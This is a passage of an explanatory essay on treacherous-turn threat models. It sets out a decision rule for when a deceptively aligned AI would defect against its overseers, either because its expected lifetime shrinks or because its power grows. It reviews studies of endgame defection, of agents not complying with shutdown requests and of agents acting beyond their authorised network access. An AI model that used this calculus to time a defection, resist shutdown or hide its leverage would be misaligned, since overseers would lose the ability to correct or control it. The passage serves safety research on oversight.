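# Warning signs that distinguish horizon-driven from power-driven AI defection

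## Two explanations of why a cooperative AI might turn

Developers judge whether an AI system is safe largely by testing it before release and watching what it does afterwards. This works as long as bad aims show up as bad behaviour. But a system that can plan, and that knows people are judging it, might have different aims from its overseers and still cooperate because that serves its own aims best for now. Overseers then need to know what would end the cooperation and whether they would see any signs beforehand.

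*Defection* here means an AI's deliberate move from cooperating with its overseers to acting against them for its own ends. *Horizon-driven* defection comes from a fall in the AI's expected remaining time. The AI expects its developers to retire it, retrain it or shut it down, so it no longer has a future in which good behaviour could benefit it. In *power-driven* defection, the AI's expected remaining time hasn't changed, but it has grown strong enough to get more by acting alone than by cooperating, however long it expects to last. Both are hypotheses about strategic AI systems, and the evidence from current models is suggestive at best and partly contradicts both.

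Overseers who believe the horizon explanation will watch retirement dates, while those who believe the power explanation will watch skills and access. Both groups are looking for a *warning sign*, an advance observation that is more likely if a serious defection is coming than if it is not.

### The treacherous turn

The power explanation is better known. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that cooperates while it is weak, increasingly so as it gets smarter, and strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough. He named this the treacherous turn. In his story, engineers conclude from years of experience with trains, cars and military robots that smarter systems are safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a sandbox (an isolated test environment),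 approve of its behavior, and release it. Their observations are all accurate, but the AI's good conduct depended on its weakness, and they tested it only while it was weak.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the usual reason a misaligned AI would hide its misalignment: people who detect it will often shut the system down or modify it, and either step can stop the AI from achieving its goals. The AI therefore pretends to be aligned until it has enough power to stop pretending, a turn the report calls "strategic betrayal". The Alignment Forum page *Treacherous Turn* adds a second explanation, which need not involve lying. A weak agent may cooperate simply because trade is its best option, and stop once it can take what it wants by force.

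Accounts differ on when a cooperative AI would turn. *Treacherous Turn*, a LessWrong wiki entry edited by plex, describes an AI that waits until it can pursue its true objective without risk, which is a demanding standard. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), describes systems that appear aligned during training and reveal different priorities once they are deployed and capable enough. This description combines deployment, which happens on a date, with capability, which is a matter of power. An overseer needs to distinguish the two to know what to watch.

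*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already separated the two explanations. It considers a trained model that pursues a goal different from the one its training rewards. If the model understands that training will alter it when it scores poorly, it has a reason to score well to protect its goal. The paper calls this deceptive alignment and sets three conditions for it. The model's goal must extend beyond the next update to its parameters, and the model must understand what training is selecting for. Because temporary good behaviour only helps the model if the threat of modification eventually ends, the model must also expect that to happen, either because training ends or because the model itself removes the threat.

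A toy example in the same work shows the version in which the model waits for a known date. A robot on a three-by-three grid plays five episodes, two in training and three in deployment. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but the robot wants corner B to be reached as often as possible, and it knows the schedule. If it heads for B in the first episode, training corrects its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. The robot is no stronger in the third episode than in the second, so the schedule alone determines when it turns. In the other version, the model removes the threat of correction through its own actions, such as exploiting a flaw in the software it runs on or manipulating its programmers.

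An AI could defect on a date it knew in advance either because its training ends then or because it will be retired then. Only retirement fits the horizon explanation, since the AI's future is about to end. The robot's future becomes safer when training ends, and it turns because defection no longer carries a penalty, which is closer to a gain in power.

Two details from Hubinger and colleagues matter for designing a test. First, the model's behavior depends on what it expects about the threat, whether or not it is correct, so a model that wrongly believes it has a chance to defect may behave in the same deceptive way. Second, a robot that couldn't tell which episode it was in would do best by defecting at random some of the time, and such a defection would not follow any change in date or strength.

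### A relationship that lasts while it pays

Economists have long studied parties who cooperate with no court to hold them to it. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) states that a party stops cooperating if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) studies *relational contracts*, which are informal agreements that hold because each side values the future of the relationship more than what it could gain by breaking the agreement. It shows that the best such contract can often take a simple stationary form, and that the need for self-enforcement restricts how much compensation the parties can promise. As Halac (2012) explains, the value of the relationship limits the payments that each party can credibly promise.

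This picture contains both explanations of AI defection. A party loses its reason to cooperate when little of the relationship remains or when it finds a better alternative. For an AI, the equivalent of pay would be whatever it values in continuing to cooperate, such as staying in operation or making progress on its goal by permitted means.

The comparison is loose in one important respect, because overseers may have little idea what an AI's alternative is worth to it. Halac's *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies a version of this problem in which an employer has private information about her outside option. If the employer has the bargaining power, she wants to understate that option to provide strong incentives, and then renege on the payments she promised. If the uninformed worker has the bargaining power, the employer wants to overstate it to capture more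 of the surplus. This is only an analogy, with the AI holding the private information, but it suggests that an AI gaining power might hide or advertise that fact, depending on who sets the terms.

### A rule for when to act

Telser's condition becomes a usable rule once a few quantities are defined. Let *c* be what the AI gains per period from cooperating, and let *W*, the prize, be the value to the AI of a successful defection. The *success chance*, *p*, is the AI's own estimate that defection now would succeed. *Leverage* is whatever raises *p*: skill, access, resources, the number of copies running, or the overseers' dependence on the AI. The *survival chance*, *s*, is the AI's own estimate that it will still be running in the next period, able to act and with its goals unchanged. The risk of retraining that replaces its goals lowers *s*, just as the risk of shutdown does. The AI gains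 nothing from a failed defection.

The AI acts now if

*pW* > *c* + *s* × (next period's *p*) × *W*

The left side is the expected value of defecting today. The right side is the value of cooperating for one more period, collecting *c*, and defecting next period if the AI still can. When *p* is constant, the rule becomes

*pW*(1 − *s*) > *c*

The left side is the expected loss from delay, which is the chance of losing the opportunity multiplied by its value. The AI acts when this expected loss exceeds one period's pay.

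The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real system. Let *c* be 1 and *W* be 100. If *s* is 0.95, the AI loses 5 percent of its opportunity with each period it delays, and it acts once *p* exceeds 0.20. If *p* instead stays at 0.10, the AI acts once *s* falls below 0.90. An AI just past the 0.20 threshold would defect with nearly four chances in five of failing, rather than wait until it could act without risk.

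Dividing both sides by (1 − *s*) shows the link to Telser. The AI acts if *pW* exceeds *c*/(1 − *s*), its expected total earnings from cooperating for as long as it lasts. At *s* = 0.95, this equals 20 periods' pay. If *p* and *s* stay constant, the AI makes the same choice whether it compares acting now with acting next period or with never acting.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches a similar now-or-never choice in a fuller model. An AI earns a reward *r* at every step, and at every step humans shut it down with a fixed probability (*p* in the paper, 1 − *s* here). The AI can instead confront the humans once, lose *C*, and earn *r* from then on with no risk of shutdown. The chance of survival acts as part of the discount factor, which sets how quickly future rewards lose value. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1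 percent chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50*r* and confrontation is worth 99*r* minus *C*, so the AI does better by confronting if *C* is below roughly 49*r*.

That calculation assumes that takeover always succeeds. If it succeeded only half the time and failure ended the AI, the 99*r* would shrink to 49.5*r*, and the same AI would do better to cooperate even if confrontation itself did it no harm. Saklakov's model captures time pressure but leaves out the probability of success, and including it can reverse the result.

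Power alone is not enough to trigger defection in either model. If *s* is 1 and *p* has stopped changing, the AI loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow to defect. In Saklakov's formula, the AI likewise has no reason to confront when the chance of shutdown is zero. So even a power-driven defection needs some risk that the opportunity will vanish, or some impatience, which has the same effect in the rule as a lower *s*. Time can therefore play a part in a defection labelled "power-driven", because the label only identifies what changed.

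### Why one defection does not reveal its cause

With the base numbers, the rule has the AI defect whenever *p* × (1 − *s*) exceeds 0.01. An AI with *p* = 0.10 and *s* = 0.95 cooperates, because the product is 0.005. If its leverage grows until *p* reaches 0.25, the product rises to 0.0125 and it defects. If its leverage stays the same but it learns of a possible retirement and *s* drops to 0.875, the product is also 0.0125 and it defects. Overseers who saw only the defection could not tell which change had caused it.

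The causes can also combine. If *p* rises to 0.15 while *s* slips to 0.93, the AI defects, although neither change would have been enough by itself. The defection then can't be attributed to time or power alone.

Leverage can raise *s* as well as *p*. The Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* page notes that a sufficiently capable agent can resist being shut down. If *p* climbs from 0.10 to 0.25 and the AI's better defences lift *s* from 0.95 to 0.97, *p*(1 − *s*) is only 0.0075, so the AI keeps cooperating even though it is far more dangerous than before. Overseers who gave it new access would be making the same mistake as Bostrom's engineers if they saw no change and concluded that its aims were good.

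Both explanations treat *c* as fixed. One commenter on *a framework for thinking about ai power seeking*, an Alignment Forum post, guesses that AIs that are not overwhelmingly strong would value their best benign alternatives at "very close to zero", because their values would hardly overlap with human ones. If *c* falls from 1 to 0.1, the AI at *s* = 0.95 acts once *p* passes 0.02 instead of 0.20. Disagreement about how much a misaligned AI could gain from cooperating can therefore change the estimated threshold tenfold. A fall in *c* could also trigger defection while *p* and *s* stayed the same, for instance if overseers withdrew work that the AI valued.

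### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares acting now only with acting next period. This is harmless while *p* and *s* are steady, but it is misleading when the AI expects a jump further off. Suppose *p* is 0.30 now, 0.30 next period and 0.90 the period after, with *s* at 0.95. Under the rule, the AI defects at once for an expected 30. An AI that looked two periods ahead would keep cooperating because waiting is worth about 83, so growing power can delay a defection as well as cause one.

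The rule also assumes a goal-directed AI with stable aims. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith describes what this requires. Planning must drive the AI's behaviour, the AI must be coherent enough to carry out a plan, and its search for plans must include options that involve going rogue. He thinks existing AI agents already satisfy many of these conditions, and he expects others to dispute this. A system whose aim changed from one conversation to the next would have no single *p* or *s* to which the rule could apply.

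Carlsmith's framework compares the AI's best rogue option with its best non-rogue option, and it allows for two factors that are missing here. One is failure aversion, the AI's dislike of a world in which it tried and failed. If failure has a value of −20 to the AI instead of 0, the threshold at *s* = 0.95 rises from 0.20 to about 0.33. The other is inhibition, the AI's dislike of what it would have to do in the attempt. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system for about $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it, but who doesn't want to lie and steal. A strong enough inhibition would keep an AI cooperating at values of *p* and *s* where the rule predicts defection. Inhibition is probably the most important omission, since it is much of what developers hope to achieve in training.

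The horizon explanation also has a difficulty, because power takes time to acquire and use. Carlsmith observes that an agent with ten minutes left to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from hacking into extra computers. For an AI close to retirement, *W* may have shrunk along with *s*. An approaching end date can provoke defection only if success would keep the AI running or achieve something it wants before it stops.

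Bostrom raises a further case, in which the AI expects its programmers to replace it with a new system that has a similar goal. Such an AI may be indifferent to being shut down, because what matters to it is that its goal survives. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure place more trust in its successor. Overseers would learn very little from its retirement date about when to worry.

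### Four possible warning signs

Despite those limits, the rule suggests patterns that overseers could look for. Small defections, in tests or where little is at stake, might cluster before an expected end date. This would resemble the *endgame effect*, a fall in cooperation as a known last round approaches. The small defections might instead begin after the AI gains leverage. Or the AI might ask for more before it defects at all, because the pay needed to keep it cooperating is *pW*(1 − *s*). At *s* = 0.95, a rise in *p* from 0.20 to 0.40 doubles that pay from 1 to 2.

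The remaining possibility is *silent waiting*, in which overseers cannot tell a misaligned AI from an aligned one by its behaviour until it defects. Hubinger and colleagues expect the harm from deceptive alignment to become visible only when the AI defects, though researchers disagree about whether failed early attempts would reveal the deception. Silent waiting is the absence of a warning sign, but the table includes it because both explanations allow for it.

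| Possible sign | What overseers would observe | Which explanation predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Defection timed to an expected end date | Small defections cluster before a retirement, retraining or shutdown that the AI expects | Horizon-driven: *s* falls |
| Defection that follows power | Small defections begin after a gain in leverage, with the expected end date unchanged | Power-driven: *p* rises |
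| Growing demands | The AI asks for more in return for the same cooperation | Chiefly power-driven, although a fall in *s* also raises the pay it needs |
| Nothing visible | Silent waiting, up to the defection itself | Either, if the AI expects overseers to act on early signs |

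## Defection timed to an expected end date

The clearest sign of horizon-driven defection would be a cluster of small defections before an end date. To look for one, overseers need to know which end date the AI expects, whether anything it cares about ends then, and how far ahead of that date to look. Game theory models differ on when defection would start, with predictions ranging from the last moment to the very beginning of the interaction.

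### Which dates could count as an end

An AI could expect at least six kinds of ending. Whether each one matters to it depends on its goal.

| Event | What stops | When the AI loses its future |
|---|---|---|
| End of an episode | One conversation, or one attempt at a task | If its goal concerns only that episode |
| Exhausted token budget | Work on a task, once the AI has used its allowance of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) | If it cannot resume the work later |
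| Shutdown | The running copy | If nobody restarts it and no other copy pursues its goal |
| Retraining | Nothing visible, since the system keeps running | If training replaces its goal |
| Retirement | Every copy the developer runs | Unless a copy survives elsewhere or a successor shares its goal |
| Replacement by a successor | The AI's role, which a newer model takes over | If the successor has a different goal |

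A coding agent may finish dozens of episodes a day. If its goal concerned only the current episode, it would have reason to defect near the end of each one, so its defections would be spread over time. An agent with a longer-term goal could ignore these endings and defect only as its retirement approached, months later. Good conduct at the end of a thousand short tasks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave before retirement.

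The relevant end date is the one the AI expects, because the survival chance *s* is the AI's own estimate. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) varied only what the agents were told about a game's length. Pairs of agents, each run by a large language model, played a game that could last at most ten periods. Chupilkin told some pairs this and told others only that the number of periods was unknown. All of the games with a known length ended in conflict, compared with 65 percent of the games with an unknown one.

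An AI cannot time its defection to a retirement date it has never come across, and it may believe in a false one. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) told some AI agents that they had used 95 percent of their token budget, regardless of how much they had actually used. Overseers who compare misconduct only with the official calendar could miss a cluster around a date that appears only in a prompt or an outdated document.

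### Whether a successor ends anything

Replacement, the threat in the blackmail experiments covered later, is the hardest of these endings to classify. Bostrom's AI, which expects a successor with a similar goal, may be indifferent to its own shutdown. For such an AI, the survival chance must account for the survival of its goal as well as its own. Suppose its developers will certainly retire it after this period, and let *q* be its estimate of the probability that the successor will share its goal and be able to act on it. Then *q* replaces *s* in the decision rule. With the earlier illustrative numbers (*c* = 1, *W* = 100, *p* = 0.10), the AI defects before retirement only if *q* is below 0.90.

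A more capable successor strengthens the case for waiting. If the AI expects its successor to have a 0.30 chance of success, leaving the attempt to the successor is worth 1 + 30*q*, compared with 10 for acting now, so the AI keeps cooperating if *q* is above 0.30. If an AI saw all its successors as allies, retirement would not act as an end date, and each AI in the line would retire without defecting.

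An AI facing retirement may or may not expect its successors to carry on its goals. Developers often train successive models with similar data and methods, so a flaw that gave one model a misaligned goal could give the next much the same goal. But developers also replace models to correct their behaviour, and a goal that arose by accident might not arise twice. A model that behaves well only to stop training from altering its goal, like the one Hubinger and colleagues described, would have little reason to trust a newly trained system to share that goal. An AI might also value its continued operation for its own sake, in which case no successor could make up for its retirement.

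Evidence on how closely successors resemble their predecessors is mixed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports how often 25 models from seven developers cooperated in simple games. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent over four generations. An AI using these figures might put *q* high for one developer and low for another. But cooperation rates are a poor guide to goals, because two models can cooperate equally often for different reasons.

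### How a known last round can undo the earlier ones

Game theorists usually explain the effect of a known end with the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Affonso used, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Suppose both players know they will play exactly ten rounds.

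*Backward induction* means solving the game from the last round to the first. In round 10, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The other player has no later round in which to retaliate, so both defect. In round 9, both players know that they will defect in round 10 whatever they do now, so they defect in round 9 as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Each player finishes with 10 points, although both would have had 30 by cooperating throughout.

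The argument requires each player to reason this way, expect the other to do so, and expect the other to expect it. A partner might instead use *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Against this partner, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points, while defecting from the ninth round onward earns only 30. Because the partner never looks ahead, the player has no reason to defect before the last round.

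The same distinction matters for an AI and its overseers. Suppose the AI is certain to survive until a fixed date and to be gone afterwards, and its chance of success stays at 0.10. Defecting now is worth 10, while waiting one period is worth 11, because the AI gets one period's reward and can still defect later with the same chance of success. It therefore waits until its final period, then defects because waiting is worth only 1.

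If the overseers foresee this and announce that they will withdraw the AI's access for the final period, the AI's last opportunity to defect comes one period earlier, and so does its defection. If they withdraw access for that period too, the defection moves earlier again. Predictable precautions can therefore make cooperation unravel, as it does when two players reason backward from the end of a game. If the overseers don't announce their precautions, the AI has no known date to act before, but an AI that suspects precautions will lower its estimate of its chance of surviving each period.

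### Cooperation that lasts until near the end

People often cooperate for much of a game with a known end, which backward induction alone can't explain. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) showed how self-interested players could do so. In its reputation model, a player thinks there is a small chance that the other plays tit-for-tat automatically. A calculating player then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because defecting would reveal that it is calculating and end the other's cooperation.

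A simplified version shows why the imitation stops near the end. Let *d* be the chance that the partner is committed, meaning that it cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Let *n* be the number of rounds left, including the current one. A player who defects now can earn at most 5 in this round and 1 in each later round, which comes to *n* + 4. A player who cooperates until the partner defects earns 3*n* from a committed partner. The worst case is a calculating partner who defects at once, which leaves the player with nothing now and 1 in each later round, or *n* − 1. Cooperating is better on average, even in that worst case, if

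3*nd* + (*n* − 1)(1 − *d*) > *n* + 4

which simplifies to

*d*(2*n* + 1) > 5

If *d* is 0.10, this condition holds whenever at least 25 rounds remain. Cooperation then lasts at least through round 76 of a 100-round game and round 976 of a 1,000-round game, so it could break down only in the last 24 rounds of either. In a ten-round game, *d* would have to exceed about 0.24 for the condition to guarantee cooperation even in the first round.

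The reputation model closely parallels AI oversight. Overseers don't know whether a well-behaved AI is aligned or calculating, and a calculating AI benefits from their doubt. It would at first behave like an aligned AI, and a longer record of good conduct would not make the period just before the expected end any safer. The model therefore predicts defection near the end, a pattern overseers might hope to see, although it may leave them little time to react.

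### A constant risk leaves no cluster

A developer might instead be equally likely to replace an AI in any period. At *s* = 0.95, the AI expects about 20 more periods, and it will still expect about 20 after running for a year. The decision rule therefore gives the same result in every period. The AI either defects at once or keeps cooperating for as long as what it receives for cooperating and its chance of success stay the same. Overseers would find no build-up before a replacement, even if the risk of replacement made the AI defect.

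Partial knowledge of a date falls between these cases. Suppose the AI knows it will be replaced after one of the next ten periods, each equally likely. Each period that passes without a replacement raises the chance that the current one is the last, from 1/10 to 1/9, then 1/8, and so on. If the AI's chance of success is 0.05, it acts once the chance of replacement after the current period exceeds 0.20, which happens in period 7. Overseers who watched only the final days before the latest possible date would be too late.

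News of a possible end can affect when an AI defects more than the end date does. In the earlier example, the possibility of retirement was enough to trigger defection, while a firm date several months away may not change an AI's behavior for months. Overseers would have to look for clusters of defections after announcements as well as before deadlines.

### What happens in round ten

Affonso's study offers the broadest test of the endgame effect in language models. Affonso defines the effect as the change in cooperation from round 9 to round 10, the final round. The analysis covers ten-round cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and several games in which players contribute to a common pot. The prompts stated the total number of rounds and the current round.

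| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

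Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54 percent of cases in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth and final round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in about 57 percent of cases in the final round, well above the 10 to 20 percent that Affonso gives as typical for people. GPT-5 Nano shows no endgame effect because it hardly cooperated to begin with.

These figures pool many opponents, which makes the slower declines hard to interpret. The larger models in the table played only scripted opponents, including some that always defect and others that retaliate, with one trial for each combination. A model that retaliates against defectors will cooperate less as the game goes on, even if the end date has no effect on it. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent after an opponent had defected. More than four in five of its defections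 after the first round immediately followed an opponent's defection. Retaliation can therefore explain most of the decline in its cooperation rate from 100 to 57 percent, and that rate did not drop between rounds 9 and 10.

Retaliation can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's defection in the last round. The published counts imply 61 ten-round sequences. The model cooperated in 33 of them in round 9 and in none in round 10. If it were retaliating, every opponent would have had to defect in round 9, including the script that always cooperates. The model's knowledge that round 10 was the last is a much better explanation. The drops in cooperation for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also too sudden to fit gradual retaliation. The result for Sonnet 4.5 also shows that Anthropic's larger models do not all behave alike.

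Affonso suggests that Gemini 3 Pro follows the reputation model, while the newer Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself. Neither reading is secure. The scripts did not account for the end of the game, and the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. Gemini 3 Pro could have simply calculated this without trying to build a reputation. Affonso acknowledges that the Claude models may just not have applied backward induction. The sample sizes are also unclear, because the supplement gives seven sequences per frontier model in one place but its tables imply 72 for Claude Opus 4.6.

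Affonso found that the Gemini 3 models' written reasoning often mentioned trust and reputation through round 9, then switched to words such as "defect" in round 10, when their behaviour changed too. An overseer who searched the reasoning for those words would have found the change only as it happened. Defection was a permitted move in these games, so the results show that the models were sensitive to a known end, but not that any model would turn on its overseers.

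### When a known end brings conflict forward

Chupilkin's games produced a different pattern. In each period, both agents chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking while the other did nothing, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran 320 games with four models, 80 under each of four conditions: known length, unknown length, unknown length with a third agent, and unknown length with public messages between agents.

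When the agents knew how long the game would last, every game ended in an attack, after an average of 1.7 peaceful periods. Sixty of the 80 games ended in the first period and one in the tenth. Some agents explained their choice with backward induction, reasoning from period 10 back to period 1 and concluding that they should attack immediately. Such arguments made up 27.3 percent of the agents' private explanations, compared with 1.2 percent when the length was unknown. The models wrote these explanations on request, and the explanations may not reflect what determined their choices, but they did change along with the behaviour.

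A known end can therefore bring defection at the start, but it did not cause most of these early attacks. When the length was unknown, 51 of 80 games already ended in the first period. When the length was known, there were 28 more conflicts, nine in the first period and 19 later. Anthropic's Sonnet accounts for 20 of those 28. It never attacked when the length was unknown, but all 20 of its games with a known length ended in conflict.

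The games with an unknown length resemble the case of constant risk, though only approximately, because Chupilkin gave the agents no probability that the game would continue. Fifty-one of their 52 conflicts began in period 1 and the other in period 2, with no cluster of attacks later. The remaining 28 games stayed peaceful to the end.

Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round while these agents attacked early, probably because the opponents and the rules differed. Affonso's scripted opponents did not adjust their play for the approaching end, and a player could go on earning points after a defection. Chupilkin's agents faced another language model that might attack first, and the first attack decided the outcome. Many of them gave this danger as their reason for attacking, even when the game's length was unknown. An AI that expects overseers to restrict it before its retirement would more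 closely resemble Chupilkin's agents, while one whose overseers follow a fixed routine would be closer to the players in Affonso's games.

To time its defection to an end date, a model also has to use that date in its decisions. Teo (2026), in the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four agents played ten rounds, and in each round they decided how many of 20 tokens to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player always earned more by keeping it.

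Only the instruction-trained version of the largest model responded to the stated horizon. It gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a known end. Smaller models gave about the same either way. Even the largest model did not reduce its contribution when Teo announced the last round, except at one sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness in the model's choices), and Teo treats that exception as noise.

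The largest Qwen model thus adjusted its behaviour to the kind of game but not to the round it was in. Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in more capable models. Capability can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 had no last-round drop either. Still, the result means that a weaker model's steady behaviour before a deadline is poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

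### Requests to stop in the middle of a task

All these experiments used artificial games. *ShutdownMod* comes closer to ordinary work by inserting a request to stop into the record of a task and asking an AI agent to respond. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They used six kinds of request and ten positions in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

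The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a signature showing that the request came from its trusted operator. The researchers counted postponing, refusing and continuing to work as non-compliance. Non-compliance was rare overall, at 0.8 percent on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, at 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench.

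If agents resisted more as their work neared its end, non-compliance should be higher when the request appears later in the record. This happened only on SWE-bench, where the rate rose from 0.33 percent in the first tenth of the record to 1.21 percent in the last. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the clearest increase there, from 1.6 to 6.1 percent. On Terminal-Bench, the overall rate peaked at 4.5 percent around the middle and fell to 1.9 percent at the end, as fewer agents called the request suspicious, put the task first or said that the work was nearly finished. On SWE-chat, the rate stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 percent throughout.

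Of the six requests, the token budget warning, which included an instruction to stop immediately, comes closest to announcing an approaching end. It produced the most non-compliance on SWE-bench, at 1.5 percent. On Terminal-Bench, scheduled shutdowns and production emergencies produced more non-compliance than the budget warning, and on SWE-chat a plain instruction to stop produced the most. In a smaller set of runs without signature checks, the budget warning had the highest rate on both SWE-bench (20.6 percent) and Terminal-Bench (31.1 percent). Some agents seem to have taken the instruction to stop as a reason to hurry. One model, Kimi K3, wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

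Biyani and colleagues also used a separate AI model to classify the reasons agents gave in the runs with signature checks. On SWE-bench, agents claimed that the work was nearly finished in 14.4 percent of non-compliant responses and put the task ahead of the request in another 12.0 percent. They gave no reason in more than half, and these unexplained responses made up most of the increase towards the end of the task. On SWE-chat, the most common stated reason was that the task came first, at 25.8 percent. There, 60.8 percent of non-compliant responses came after the agent had received confirmation that the signature was valid, so doubt about who sent the request can't explain every case.

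An agent that keeps working after it learns its run is ending may be defecting because time is short, but a desire to finish the assigned task would explain much of the same behaviour. One of the stop requests helps to separate the two explanations. It told the agent that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use its changes, so the agent faced the same immediate stop but finishing the work no longer served a purpose. This request produced the least non-compliance on all three sets of tasks, although an emergency halt from a human overseer produced even less in the runs without signature checks. The requests also differed in wording and apparent source, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cancelling the task.

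The position of a request within a task does not measure how much time the agent expects to have. A request near the start ends the run just as quickly as one near the end, so the chance of survival is equally low in both cases, but the agent has done more work by the time of the later request. The rise on SWE-bench could therefore reflect the appeal of finishing a nearly complete task, with no change in the agent's horizon.

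Non-compliance is also not necessarily defection, because an agent may disobey its operator to finish the job it was given, without pursuing any goal of its own. The researchers note that they tested only goals supplied in the prompt, and that an AI that acquired a misaligned goal in training might resist more. They also measured only behavior after a request arrived. A horizon-driven AI would have reason to act earlier, and one that manipulated its operator into never sending the request would have counted as fully compliant.

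## Defection once the AI has enough power

Overseers who expect power-driven defection will want to track the AI's leverage and take extra care once it passes some level, but they can measure only part of it. And an AI whose power is still growing has a reason to keep waiting, even after defecting now has become worth more to it than never defecting.

### Five sources of leverage

Overseers can't observe *p*, but they can observe some of the things that raise it, such as the AI's skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no planted way in, and asked AI models to take control of part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

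A model's true skill can be much higher than such tests show. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, and it presented the results as the models' minimum capabilities. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model might have improved the results. A model might also *sandbag*, or underperform on purpose, and AISI has compared ten methods for detecting this.

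Overseers can easily count the resources they supply. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Overseers would have no such record of money or computing power that an AI obtained elsewhere. Skill and resources are also hard to separate, because AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability.

Access can be hard to measure, even though overseers grant the permissions. On Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave them a better starting position than the testers had intended. In a separate exercise in July 2026, AISI compared two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs. According to OpenAI, the evaluators had switched on live internet access so that agents could download tools. They later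 identified 19 events in which agents acted outside the simulated networks, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluators knew about the internet access, but some agents used it for a purpose the evaluators had not authorised.

A developer can count the copies of a model on its own machines but not any that have escaped. AISI's RepliBench tests whether models have the abilities needed to replicate themselves, but it doesn't measure how many copies exist. Extra copies also add little to *p* unless they would act together.

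The overseers' dependence on the AI is probably the hardest warning sign to measure. *Scheming AIs* considers a developer that uses one model to help train the next. The first model might influence its successor's goals if it knew how to shape them and could do so despite monitoring. Overseers can record how much of the work the AI does, but they might have to switch it off for a while to find out how well they could manage without it.

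| Source of leverage | What overseers can measure | What only the AI may know |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Test performance, as a lower bound | Abilities it has held back |
| Access | The permissions they granted | Flaws that open other systems to it |
| Resources | Computing power and money they supply | Anything it has obtained elsewhere |
| Copies | Copies on the developer's machines | Copies elsewhere, and whether copies would act together |
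| Overseers' dependence | The share of the work the AI does | Weak points in the work it has taken over |

The AI may also misjudge its leverage. If it overestimates *p*, it will defect too early and probably fail, which would give overseers a warning they would not get from a better-calibrated AI.

### Adding growth to the rule

The base rule compares defecting now with collecting one more period's pay and defecting next period. Suppose the AI expects its chance of success to grow by a fraction *g* each period. Next period's chance is then *p*(1 + *g*), and the AI acts now if

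*pW* > *c* + *s* × *p*(1 + *g*) × *W*

which rearranges to

*pW*(1 − *s*(1 + *g*)) > *c*

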